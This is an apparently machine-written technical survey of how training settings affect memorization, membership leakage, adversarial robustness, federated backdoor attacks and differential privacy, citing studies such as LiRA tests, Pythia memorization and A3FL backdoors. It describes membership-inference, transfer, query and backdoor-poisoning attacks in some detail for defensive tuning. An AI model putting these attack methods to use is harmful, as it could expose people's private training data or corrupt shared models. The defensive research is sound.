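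In their image study, Jebreel and Sánchez selected each checkpoint by validation accuracy, which left the models with a lot of excess confidence for regularization to remove. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped training every model, including the undefended ones, at its lowest held-out loss. This prevented most of the overfitting that longer training would have caused, which left less for the regularizers to correct.

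The studies also scored different records. LiRA's true-positive rate counts every training picture equally, and most pictures resemble others in the set. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues scored only the secrets, which the model could not learn to predict from other examples. The 2.7% of CIFAR-10 members that LiRA still found after regularization may include many unusual pictures. That would follow from Feldman's long-tail argument, but Jebreel and Sánchez did not report results for rare pictures separately.

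Data augmentation, the most effective regularizer for images, also has no simple counterpart for secrets in text. A network can train on a different version of a truck image in every epoch, because rotating or recoloring the truck doesn't change what it is. Changing the digits of a phone number makes it a different number, so the model has to train on the same digits each time.

The strength of weight decay depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on its own setting. On the 20 medical cases, training took at most about 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. If the optimizer applied weight decay as AdamW does, a setting of 0.3 would shrink the weights by less than 0.05% in total. Over a full run of the second CIFAR-10 recipe, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by more than a third. Weight decay may therefore fail in short fine-tuning runs because it barely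 changes the weights. This does not explain why dropout also failed, since dropout acts at full strength on every step.

One result seems to contradict the general failure of regularizers, but checkpoint selection is a more likely cause than weight decay. On the essays, the 1-billion-weight model had a leakage score of 0.63 with a weight decay of 0.01 and 0.37 with 0.1. The stronger setting would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% over the two epochs that this model typically needed. The first two epochs had nearly equal held-out loss, so a tiny difference can select a checkpoint that leaks about half as much.

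Regularization works well for removing excess confidence from a model trained from scratch for many epochs, but it is much less reliable for protecting a particular secret in a fine-tuned language model. The TRAP penalty protected secrets better in these tests.

### When memorization forms during pretraining

In pretraining, the model starts without any knowledge of language and sees far more text than in fine-tuning. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) traces memorization through the saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. It counts a passage as memorized if a model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly.

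The experiment used four groups of 32 sampled passages. Two groups contained memorized passages, which appeared more than five times in the training data in one group and up to five times in the other. The remaining two were control groups of passages that appeared about as often but that the final model had not memorized.

In the 1-billion-weight model, the loss on frequent memorized passages separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on rare ones did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top guess was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, nearly twice the share for the controls. Its score on a test of basic grammar first plateaued at about the same time.

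Memorization in these models therefore began before or alongside basic language learning, whereas models in the fine-tuning experiments mostly learned the shared patterns first and memorized later. A developer can't expect to stop pretraining early and get a model that knows the language but has memorized nothing.

Eichin and colleagues also studied why some passages need many repetitions. They split each update to the weights into parts, such as the part from one training passage or from weight decay. The effect of each part on a passage's loss is:

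change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the passage's loss changes when the weights change. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the update moves the weights in a direction that lowers that loss.

The memorized passages aligned well with the updates they caused. For most of training, this alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent passages and about 0.25 for rare ones, compared with about 0.18 for the controls. Frequent passages had negative alignment with the updates from other data and from weight decay, so the model kept partly forgetting them and needed the repetitions to relearn them. Rare memorized passages had close to zero alignment with the updates from other data, so later training hardly disturbed them.

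Weight decay in pretraining mostly reduces memorization of text that appears many times, and has less effect on rare text, which may be more sensitive. Its effect also weakened as models grew. In the largest models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, it slightly favored the memorized passages on average.

The method has important limits. The samples were small, and the researchers had to simulate the updates because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimizer state. They also could not reproduce memorization for 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier dataset listed as memorized, possibly because of small numerical differences between computers.

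Developers may be able to spot likely memorization early. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the loss told memorized passages from controls with 84.4% accuracy in the 1-billion-weight model and 77.3% in the largest model. Adding the sensitivity, update size and alignment scores raised accuracy to 90.6% and 88.3%, respectively. The test used 128 passages per model, and scoring a whole training set this way would take too much computation.

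### Pretraining on the same data many times

Most language models train on their pretraining data about once, but developers are running short of good new text. One response is to repeat the data and regularize more. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports that earlier work had found that stronger regularization, especially heavier weight decay, delays overfitting when data repeats.

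Min trained models on a fixed set of 1 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, the best held-out loss was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences and 2.977 with batches of 64. The best number of epochs rose from 8 to 20 with the smaller batches. Weight decay mattered more with large batches. With batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 worked best from the first epoch onward.

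Min then lowered the loss to 2.946 by cutting the documents into new sequences in every epoch, using the same weights for the model's input and output vocabulary, and applying weight decay to those weights. The best number of epochs rose again, to 32. For a model with 153 million weights, it rose from 40 to 112 and then to 240.

Min's comparisons measure held-out loss and performance on other language tasks, not leakage, and there are reasons to expect both more and less leakage. Smaller batches narrowed the average gap between training and held-out loss, a rough sign of less memorization. Cutting documents in new places may make long passages harder to memorize word for word.

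But a model that trains for 32 epochs sees every document 32 times, including any that contain a person's address. As in the mixture experiment, held-out loss can keep improving during those epochs because the model is still learning patterns that most documents share. A developer who adopts such a recipe should plant random secrets in the data and measure their exposure after different numbers of epochs.

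### Choosing the settings

The following procedure uses these results to choose settings for a model trained on sensitive data:

1. Before training, set aside records that contain rare or sensitive details, and keep all copies of one person's details on the same side of the split. Include enough of these records in the held-out data to score them separately.
2. Try several learning rates and choose the lowest one that reaches the required performance. Tune it again after any change in batch size.
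3. Stop at the lowest held-out loss, not the highest accuracy. If two checkpoints are nearly tied, choose the earlier one.
4. Plot the held-out loss of the rare records as a separate curve. If it starts to rise while the average is still falling, compare the leakage of a checkpoint from before the rise with that of the best-validation checkpoint.
5. For images, make the alterations to the training pictures stronger before increasing dropout or weight decay. Before publishing the weights, check how the chosen weight decay affects reconstruction.
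6. Compute the loss ratio for the whole model, then test the rare and sensitive records directly with LiRA or TRA. Run the test on an untrained model too, to see what score chance alone produces.

The results of these checks point to different problems:

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss ratio is far above 2. | The model is overconfident on its training data in general. | Stop earlier or regularize more. |
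| The loss ratio is low, but accuracy is poor. | The model has learned too little. | Regularize less or train for longer. |
| Average held-out loss is falling, but the loss on rare records is rising. | Common examples are keeping training going while the model memorizes rare ones. | Lower the learning rate or use an earlier checkpoint. |
| The validation curve and loss ratio look healthy, but attacks separate training secrets from unseen ones. | The averages hide leakage from a few records. | Use a defense that acts on individual tokens, such as TRAP, or train with differential privacy. |

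## Training settings and resistance to manipulated inputs

Training settings also affect how easily an attacker can fool the finished model with adversarial examples. A setting that makes one kind of attack harder can make another easier.

### The optimizer's solution and the attacks it resists

Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an input, and they can measure the size of the change in several ways. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, such as a pixel value. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

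Suppose a linear classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the point (3, 4) with label +1. Many pairs of weights give this point a score of 1 or more. An optimizer that prefers small weights picks one of them, and its choice depends on how it measures the size of the weights. The last three columns show how far an attacker has to move the point to bring its score down to zero:

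| Measure of weight size that the optimizer keeps small | Weights | L2 change | L-infinity change | L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 5 | 3.57 | 6.25 |
| L1 | (0, 0.25) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| L-infinity | (0.143, 0.143) | 4.95 | 3.5 | 7 |

An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can lower the score by at most ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|). To lower the score by 1, the attacker needs an ε of at least 1/0.28, or about 3.57, for the weights (0.12, 0.16), and at least 1/0.25, or 4, for (0, 0.25). Weights with a small L1 size therefore resist L-infinity changes best. Similarly, weights with a small L-infinity size resist L1 changes best, and weights with a small L2 size resist L2 changes best.

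Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, used this pairing to work out which attack each optimizer resists in linear models:

- **Gradient descent** gives the most resistance to L2 changes.
- **Sign gradient descent**, which moves every weight by the same amount, gives the most resistance to L1 changes.
- **Coordinate descent**, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, gives the most resistance to L-infinity changes.

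Each method reaches the most resistant linear classifier for its measure without extra computation. The proof assumes that a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly, that the loss is exponential, and that the steps stay below a certain size. The result describes the limit of endless training. It covers changes to the training points, so it does not guarantee the same resistance on new inputs.

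Architecture affects which input changes a model resists, even when the model is linear. Faghri and colleagues showed that a linear convolutional network trained by gradient descent resists a different kind of change, one measured by the largest change to any single frequency in the input.

Habani and colleagues' analysis of Adam suggests a similar conclusion. Adam tends to keep the largest weight small, which corresponds to the last row of the table. In a linear model, its solution should therefore resist L1 changes well but L-infinity changes poorly. Experiments on images often use an L-infinity limit.

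### Why training can miss a robust network

In a linear model, the solution with the smallest weights is also the hardest to attack, as long as the measure of weight size matches the measure of attack size. This can fail in ReLU networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that gradient descent can converge to a network that is easy to fool even when a much more robust one fits the same data.

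They studied networks with one hidden layer, two classes, and training examples that are nearly at right angles to each other. For example, suppose there are 100 training examples, 50 in each class, all exactly at right angles. Each has a length of 100 in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Both of the following networks give every example a score of +1 or −1, matching its label:

- **One unit per example.** Each unit points at one example and has a threshold that keeps it switched off for all the others. An attacker has to move an example by at least 50 to bring its score to zero.
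- **One unit per class.** Each unit points in the average direction of its class. A change of 10 is enough, because the attacker can move the example slightly away from all 50 examples of its own class and slightly toward all 50 of the other class.

The squared weights sum to about 200 in the first network and 0.28 in the second. Gradient descent tends toward small weights, so it favors averaging.

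A trained network may not look exactly like the second one, but Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying the conditions for that bias has the same weakness. To build the attack, add up all the training examples of one class, subtract those of the other, and shrink the result. Subtracting this vector from any example of the first class, or adding it to any example of the second, flips the label. If both classes are reasonably common, the size of the vector is at most a constant times:

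√(d / m)

Here d is the number of input dimensions and m is the number of training examples. The robust network withstands changes proportional to √d, so the gap between the two grows with m.

The attack vector depends only on the training data, so it works on every network of this type that gradient descent could produce, whatever its width or starting weights. This may help explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

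The theorem assumes gradient descent in very small steps, a logistic or exponential loss, and a network that fits all its training examples. It also requires either fewer training examples than input dimensions or few examples on the margin. In experiments, however, the same kind of vector flipped the predictions for almost all the examples in datasets much larger than the input dimension, and the size of the vector required did not change with wider networks.

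*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and much larger datasets. It assumed that the data falls into clusters, each with a single label, whose centers are nearly at right angles to each other. The trained network has high test accuracy even if it has seen only a modest number of examples from each cluster. But adding the same small change to each input, or subtracting it, flips almost all of the network's predictions. The size of this change follows the same formula, with the number of clusters in place of the number of examples.

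A network with one unit per cluster can also be robust in this setting. When the clusters are tight, so is the simple rule of giving each input the label of its nearest training example. The weakness therefore comes from the solution that training tends to find, and making the network wider doesn't remove it.

These theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and data with a limited number of well-separated clusters. They prove that training can cause the problem, but they do not show how much it contributes to the vulnerability of deep image classifiers.

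### When the bias can favor robustness

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed changing the activation function so that averaging is no longer the cheapest solution. Their version multiplies each unit's response by a penalty that depends on the angle between the input and the direction the unit points in:

response = ReLU response × cos(angle)^(p − 1)

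With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU unit. If p = 3 and a class has 50 clusters with centers at right angles to each other, the average direction of the class has a cosine of about 0.14 with each center. A unit pointing in that direction therefore loses 98% of its response, while a unit pointing directly at a center loses none.

Min and Vidal compared the two solutions for cluster centers of length 1. With 100 clusters, a change of about 0.1 fools the classifier that averages, and with more clusters an even smaller change is enough. The classifier with units for individual clusters withstands changes of up to about 0.7, whatever the number of clusters. They proved this for classifiers that they built by hand. They conjectured that training reaches these solutions, and their experiments on small networks supported the conjecture. If the exponent is too high, the units respond to almost nothing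 and training stalls.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the part of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU networks, assuming that the cluster centers are exactly at right angles to each other, the starting weights are small, and only the first layer is trained. Gradient descent made each unit an average of the cluster centers after a finite number of steps, so the weakness doesn't require infinitely long training.

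They also proved that more detailed labels can prevent it. If the labels identify the cluster as well as the class, the network learns the clusters separately, and the two-class classifier built from it has the best possible order of robustness. For a real dataset, this might mean labeling each picture with the species instead of just "bird" or "not bird". In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained with more detailed labels were also more robust, but this approach requires someone to provide those labels.

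### Why smoothness helps against one attack and hurts against another

An attacker without the model's weights can use a **transfer attack**, which creates adversarial examples on substitute models called surrogates, or a **query attack**, which searches for adversarial examples by querying the target model.

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that the learning rate has opposite effects on these attacks. They explain this through the model's smoothness, or how gradually its loss changes as its input changes. A smooth model has low curvature, meaning that its gradient is similar at nearby inputs.

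A high learning rate favors smooth models because large steps can't settle in a narrow valley of the loss. At learning rate η, each step of gradient descent in a valley with curvature h multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh, so the steps overshoot by more and more if ηh is above 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20, while with a rate of 0.001 it can settle where the curvature is anywhere below 2,000. This is curvature with respect to the weights, but Zimmer and Karame found that models trained at lower rates also had higher curvature with respect to the input.

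**Query attacks** work better on models with high curvature. Suppose the loss on an input has to rise by c before the label changes. If g is the size of the gradient and σ the curvature, the smallest change that works is at least:

c/g − 2σc²/g³

With c = 1 and g = 2, the smallest change that succeeds is 0.4 when the curvature σ is 0.4, and 0.2 when σ is 1.2. Higher curvature therefore lets a smaller change succeed, which should make it easier for the attacker to find one within a limited number of queries.

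**Transfer attacks** depend on how similar the target is to the surrogate. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, give an approximation for an attacker who makes an L2 change of size ε:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × g × cosine similarity of the two models' gradients

An attack built on a surrogate model works as well as one that uses the target's own weights if the two models' gradients point the same way, and has almost no effect if they are at right angles. Zimmer and Karame compared a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with targets trained at various rates. The median gradient similarity was about 0.25 for targets trained at high rates and approached 0 for those trained at the lowest rates.

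These measurements support the explanation better than the paper's formal argument does. The paper gives an upper limit on how often attacks transfer and concludes that the limit falls as the target becomes less smooth. But in the formula, higher curvature in the target by itself raises the limit, so the limit falls only if the similarity between gradients drops enough to outweigh this.

### What the experiments found

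Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and changed one setting at a time. The defaults were a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. Momentum is the fraction of the previous step that carries over into the next one.

The attacks covered 1,000 test images and could change each color value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. The transfer attack used ten surrogate models with various architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack used the model's output scores and was limited to 500 queries per image.

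They tested single models and groups of models that average their outputs. In some groups every model trained on all the data, and in others each model trained on its own separate share. The table gives the share of images classified correctly without an attack and under each attack:

| Learning rate | Single model: no attack | Single model: transfer | Single model: query | Three models on separate data: no attack | Three models: transfer | Three models: query |
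|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

The paper's headline gain against transfer attacks, up to 64%, is in percentage points and applies to the group of three models. Their accuracy under attack rose from 2% at the highest learning rates to 66% at a learning rate of 0.001. Lowering the rate from the default to 0.001 raised accuracy under attack by 59 points but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 92% to 83%.

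The gain of up to 28% against query attacks is the rise from 20% to 48% in the last column, between a very low learning rate and the default one. Raising the rate beyond the default brought no further improvement, so an engineer who already uses a typical learning rate has little to gain against query attacks by increasing it.

The other settings followed a similar pattern, with smaller or less regular effects. For a single model, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 27%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 91% without an attack and from 34% to 28% under the query attack. Lowering weight decay also improved accuracy under the transfer attack, but the results varied irregularly between neighboring values. Momentum made almost no difference to a single model until it was high enough to reduce accuracy.

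The trade-off was worse on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 69% to 56%.

Part of the protection against transfer attacks may come from the attacker not knowing the target's training settings. All the surrogates used default settings, and Zimmer and Karame did not test surrogates trained at the target's low learning rate, whose gradients might resemble the target's more closely. Neither attack used the target's weights, so the results don't show how well a model with published weights would resist attack.

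### Optimizer, architecture and separate training data

Zimmer and Karame focused on numerical settings because, they write, earlier work had found that the optimizer, architecture and learning-rate schedule have minimal effect on robustness. They cite Andreina and colleagues, who trained groups of models on separate shares of the data. In some groups, the models also had different architectures, optimizers and schedules, drawn at random from lists that included nine optimizers and five schedules. The method improved accuracy under the transfer attack by up to about 40% on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.1% to 13.5%.

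Most of that improvement probably came from separating the data. In the later experiments, seven models with the same architecture, optimizer and default settings classified 63% of images correctly under the transfer attack when each trained on its own share of the data, and 0% when all seven trained on the full dataset. Without an attack, accuracy was 86% with separate shares and 96% with the full dataset.

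This finding doesn't contradict the theorems about optimizers. Faghri and colleagues studied how far an attacker has to move a training point in a linear model, while these experiments measured how often attacks on one deep network also work on others.

### Searching for settings that resist both attacks

Zimmer and Karame then looked for recipes that do reasonably well against both attacks. A genetic algorithm tried 100 combinations of settings, keeping and recombining the better ones. It aimed for high accuracy on unaltered images and a high score against whichever attack did more damage. The table compares some of the winners with an adversarially trained model, which learns from attacked examples:

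| Model | No attack | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, average over the settings tried earlier | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| Single model, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven models on the full data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five models on separate data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarially trained model | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning a single model helped greatly against transfer attacks but barely against query attacks. Groups of models did better against both attacks combined, though each use takes more computation.

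The winning recipes differed widely. The single model used a learning rate of 0.13 with batches of 1,024, and the group of five used a rate of 0.0017 with batches of 32. Three of the four winners had a much lower ratio of learning rate to batch size than the default recipe, and the fourth had almost no weight decay. An engineer therefore has to tune the settings together rather than copy one value from these results.

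In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, stronger weight decay usually reduced membership leakage, so a training recipe that lowers weight decay to resist transfer attacks may need a separate leakage test.

The tuned recipes trained for 41 epochs on average, compared with 186 for the default settings, not counting the search for those recipes. The researchers chose the recipes by their scores against these two attacks, so the recipes may do worse against others.

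### Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training was more robust than the tuned recipes in every comparison, by 21 percentage points on average. Instead of minimizing the loss on the original examples, it minimizes the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

minimize over θ: the average over training examples of [ the maximum of loss(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ of size at most ε ]

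For each batch, the training program first searches for the change to each example that raises the loss most, usually by taking several gradient steps on the input. It then updates the weights using the altered examples.

In the two-weight example, suppose the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1. The worst version of (3, 4) is then (2, 3), which scores 0.72 with the weights (0.12, 0.16) and 0.75 with (0, 0.25), so adversarial training favors the second pair. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε reduces the score by ε times the L1 size of the weights, so adversarial training directly penalizes a large L1 size. Coordinate descent reaches the same kind of solution through its implicit bias, but only in linear models. Adversarial training also works for deep networks and for any attack limit the engineer chooses.

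The method has several costs:

- **Computation.** If the search takes ten gradient steps, each batch needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Zimmer and Karame put the cost at up to 40 hours on a graphics processor per model.
- **Accuracy.** The adversarially trained model in their comparison was 86% accurate on unaltered images, while an ordinary model with default settings reached 95%.
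- **Choosing the limit.** The engineer has to fix ε in advance. If it is too small, the model gets little protection. If it is extremely large, the best the model can do is predict the most common label for every input, as Faghri and colleagues point out.

The best limit depends on the data. Suppose the two-weight example has a second training point at (−3, −4) with label −1. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 5, both points can reach (0, 0), so no classifier can label every altered version correctly. A classifier can do so only if the limit is below 4, but an engineer usually can't determine this threshold directly from a real dataset.

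Even with the right limit, adversarial training may not find the most robust classifier. Because it minimizes average loss, it can produce a classifier that gets one training example wrong but is more confident on the rest.

Loss on ordinary held-out examples does not measure resistance to attacks, so an engineer using adversarial training should also test on attacked held-out examples when choosing the stopping point and weight decay. Adversarial training pushes the model to fit a whole neighborhood around each training example, which could make it treat those examples more differently from new ones. Running LiRA on the finished model would test for this membership leakage.

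### Backdoors in federated training

In federated learning, a central server averages the participants' updates, so a malicious participant can send updates that plant a backdoor in the shared model. The honest participants can't see or control these updates, but their own training settings affect how well the model learns the backdoor.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) uses a simplified model of one training round to show how the honest participants' learning rate affects an attack. Suppose 10% of participants are malicious, and their gradients are as large as the honest ones but point in the opposite direction. The malicious participants then need a learning rate more than nine times the honest one to determine which way the shared model moves. If honest participants use a higher learning rate, the attackers have to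 raise theirs too, which can make the model fail visibly.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, of whom ten were malicious. The server selected ten participants in each round. The table shows how many percentage points each change by the honest participants took off the highest success rate that four published attacks could reach:

| Change by honest participants | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
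|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Passes over their own data per round, from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | no clear result |

With FCBA, some combinations of batch sizes made the whole model collapse, so changing the batch size had no clear effect. Learning rates of 0.05 and 0.2 gave about the same accuracy on normal images. Stronger weight decay had little effect during an attack but made the backdoor fade much sooner afterward.

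The researchers recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that declines slowly, ten local passes per round and batches of 32. They tested these settings against attackers who adjusted their settings in response. Without any other defense, the success rate of A3FL, the most persistent attack, fell by 10.3 points during the attack and by 51.5 points afterward. The backdoor lasted 98.6% fewer rounds, and accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 points. A3FL still worked while the attackers were active. Even with a defense called FoolsGold added, its success rate was 72.8%, down from 95.0% with the original settings.

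These results also suggest that some published attacks look stronger than they are. In A3FL's original experiments, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept it at 0.02 instead, the backdoor's success after the attack fell by about 42%, though accuracy on normal images also fell by up to 9.7%.

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more passes over the data help against backdoors, but the experiments showing this tested only image classifiers and did not measure how much the models leaked about their training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that higher learning rates and longer training generally made fine-tuned language models memorize more. Participants with sensitive data should therefore test for leakage before adopting these settings.

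## Training with differential privacy

A leakage test covers only the attacks that an engineer runs. Differential privacy limits what every attack on a single record can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does this by adding randomness to training. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outcomes:

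probability(training on D ends in S) ≤ e^ε × probability(training on D′ ends in S) + δ

The outcome is the finished weights and anything later computed from them. With a small ε, training without any one record would probably have produced much the same model. The δ term allows for rare exceptions, and engineers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Bhusal, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon*, describe the usual form of each training step:

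1. **Sample a batch.** Each of the N records joins the batch independently with the same probability, which gives an expected batch size of B.
2. **Compute a separate gradient for each record.** Ordinary training needs only their average, so this takes more memory and time.
3. **Clip each gradient.** If a gradient is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
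4. **Add up the clipped gradients and add noise.** The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. **Divide by B and update the weights.** The optimizer uses the noisy average as it would use an ordinary gradient.

A program called a privacy accountant then combines the privacy cost of all the steps into one ε for the chosen δ.

Clipping ensures that any one record changes the gradient sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Random sampling adds protection because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the record. The optimizer uses only the noisy gradient, so its calculations don't weaken the privacy guarantee, which is the same for SGD, Adam and Muon.

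Clipping also distorts learning. Suppose two records have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the clipping threshold C is 1. Their sum is (10, 1) before clipping and (1, 1) after it, so the record with the larger gradient loses most of its influence. Examples that the model gets badly wrong tend to have large gradients, and they include the rare examples that, by Feldman's long-tail argument, an accurate model has to memorize.

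Some architectures need changes too. With batch normalization, one record affects the gradients of the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that record's influence. Engineers usually replace batch normalization with group normalization, which normalizes each record separately.

### What each setting does

Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe, in *R+R*, a replication study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, explain how the settings affect ε:

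| Setting | Effect of raising it on privacy | Effect of raising it on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping threshold C | None, because the noise grows with C | Less distortion from clipping, but more noise |
| Noise multiplier σ | Better (lower ε) | Less accurate updates |
| Batch size B | Worse (higher ε) | The noise is spread over more records |
| Number of epochs | Worse (higher ε) | More updates to learn from |

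More training data lowers ε as well, but an engineer with sensitive data can rarely get more of it.

In practice, engineers choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of epochs first, and the accountant works out how much noise they need. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, give an approximate rule for the noise that remains in each coordinate of the averaged gradient:

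noise ≈ constant × C × √(T × log(1/δ)) / (N × ε)

Here T is the number of steps. The rule holds only when ε is small enough for the chosen batch size and number of steps. The batch size does not affect the noise if T is fixed. With a fixed number of epochs, making the batch four times as large cuts the number of steps to a quarter and halves the noise in each step, but very large batches leave too few steps for the model to learn from. Private training suits large datasets because, under this rule, ten times as many records cut the noise tenfold for the same number of steps.

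### What epsilon means for an attacker

Suppose S contains every outcome that would make an attacker flag a certain record as a training member. The probability of S is the attack's TPR if the record was in the training data, and its FPR if it was not. The definition then gives:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The attacker's odds that the record was in the training data can also rise by a factor of at most e^ε, if δ is negligible. The table ignores δ:

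| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible certainty, starting from a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no limit | 97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which does not limit the TPR. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second bound, but it only caps the TPR at 99.97%. A guarantee with ε = 8 still restricts an attacker who wants almost no false alarms, because at an FPR of 0.001% the TPR can be at most about 3%.

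The rates in this formula are for one record over many possible training runs, so the limit holds even for the most exposed person in the dataset. The TPR in a standard LiRA test, by contrast, is an average over all records.

The value of ε also depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single records and a person contributed three, the guarantee for that person weakens to 3ε. Some researchers define neighboring datasets by adding or removing a record, and others by replacing one. Gaponov and colleagues note that a guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove definition implies only 2ε under replacement. An engineer should check these definitions, and δ, before comparing two models by ε.

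### Why measured leakage can be low at a large epsilon

Attacks on models trained with a large ε often reveal little about the training data, partly because the guarantee assumes a stronger attacker than most models face. It holds even if the attacker sees the weights after every step. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD defends against someone who has the weights, while a deployed language model exposes only its outputs. The guarantee also covers the worst possible record, one whose gradient reaches the clipping norm C and stands out at every step, and few real records are like that.

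Some of the drop in memorization under private training comes from large batches rather than noise, because larger batches mean fewer updates in the same number of epochs. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small language models for computer-security teams, attributes most of the drop it measured to the smaller number of updates. A non-private run with equally few updates would probably have memorized much less too.

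Low measured leakage at ε = 8 shows only how well the tested attacks worked. Tampered starting weights like Feng and Tramèr's can push leakage close to the formal limit. An engineer who relies on the gap between measured leakage and that limit is assuming that the attacker hasn't interfered with training and that nobody will find a better attack.

### Learning rate, clipping and batch size

Settings that work well in ordinary training often work badly under DP-SGD. Gaponov and colleagues trained image classifiers and a small language model with ε = 8, tuning the learning rate and momentum separately at each batch size. The best batch size was 15 to 300 times as large as without privacy. It rose from 32–64 sequences to 1,024–4,096 for the language model, and from 256 or fewer images to 5,000–10,000 for CIFAR-10. They call batch size the dominant hyperparameter, in line with most earlier work.

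The Karlsruhe study did not confirm this. Morsbach and colleagues collected six common claims about DP-SGD and tested them with 3,822 combinations of settings, on six datasets and six architectures, with ε between 3 and 7.5. They then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained:

| Setting | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 23–28% |
| Clipping threshold | 23–24% |
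| Learning rate and clipping threshold, including their interaction | 59–60% |
| Number of epochs | 0.1–2.6% |
| Batch size | 0.4–1.7% |

Larger batches helped on some datasets and architectures, hurt on others, and sometimes made no difference.

The way Morsbach and colleagues sampled settings helps reconcile the two results. They drew batch sizes uniformly, from 16 up to the whole dataset. On a dataset of 50,000 images, only about 2% of draws fall below 1,000, so the study provides little evidence about the small batches that hurt most in Gaponov and colleagues' tests. Morsbach and colleagues also drew learning rates and clipping thresholds from a wide range, between 0.00001 and 10. Many of those values ruin training at any batch size, which makes batch size look less important. An engineer should therefore start with a batch far larger than usual, then spend most of the tuning effort on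 the learning rate and clipping threshold.

Those two need tuning together. If every gradient is longer than C, clipping gives them all length C. An SGD update is then:

update = −η × C × (sum of directions + σ × standard Gaussian noise) / B

When every example's gradient is clipped, halving the clipping norm C and doubling the learning rate η leaves the update unchanged, so only their product matters. Consistent with this, Morsbach and colleagues found that on images a high clipping norm worked best with a low learning rate, and vice versa. The pattern was weaker on text.

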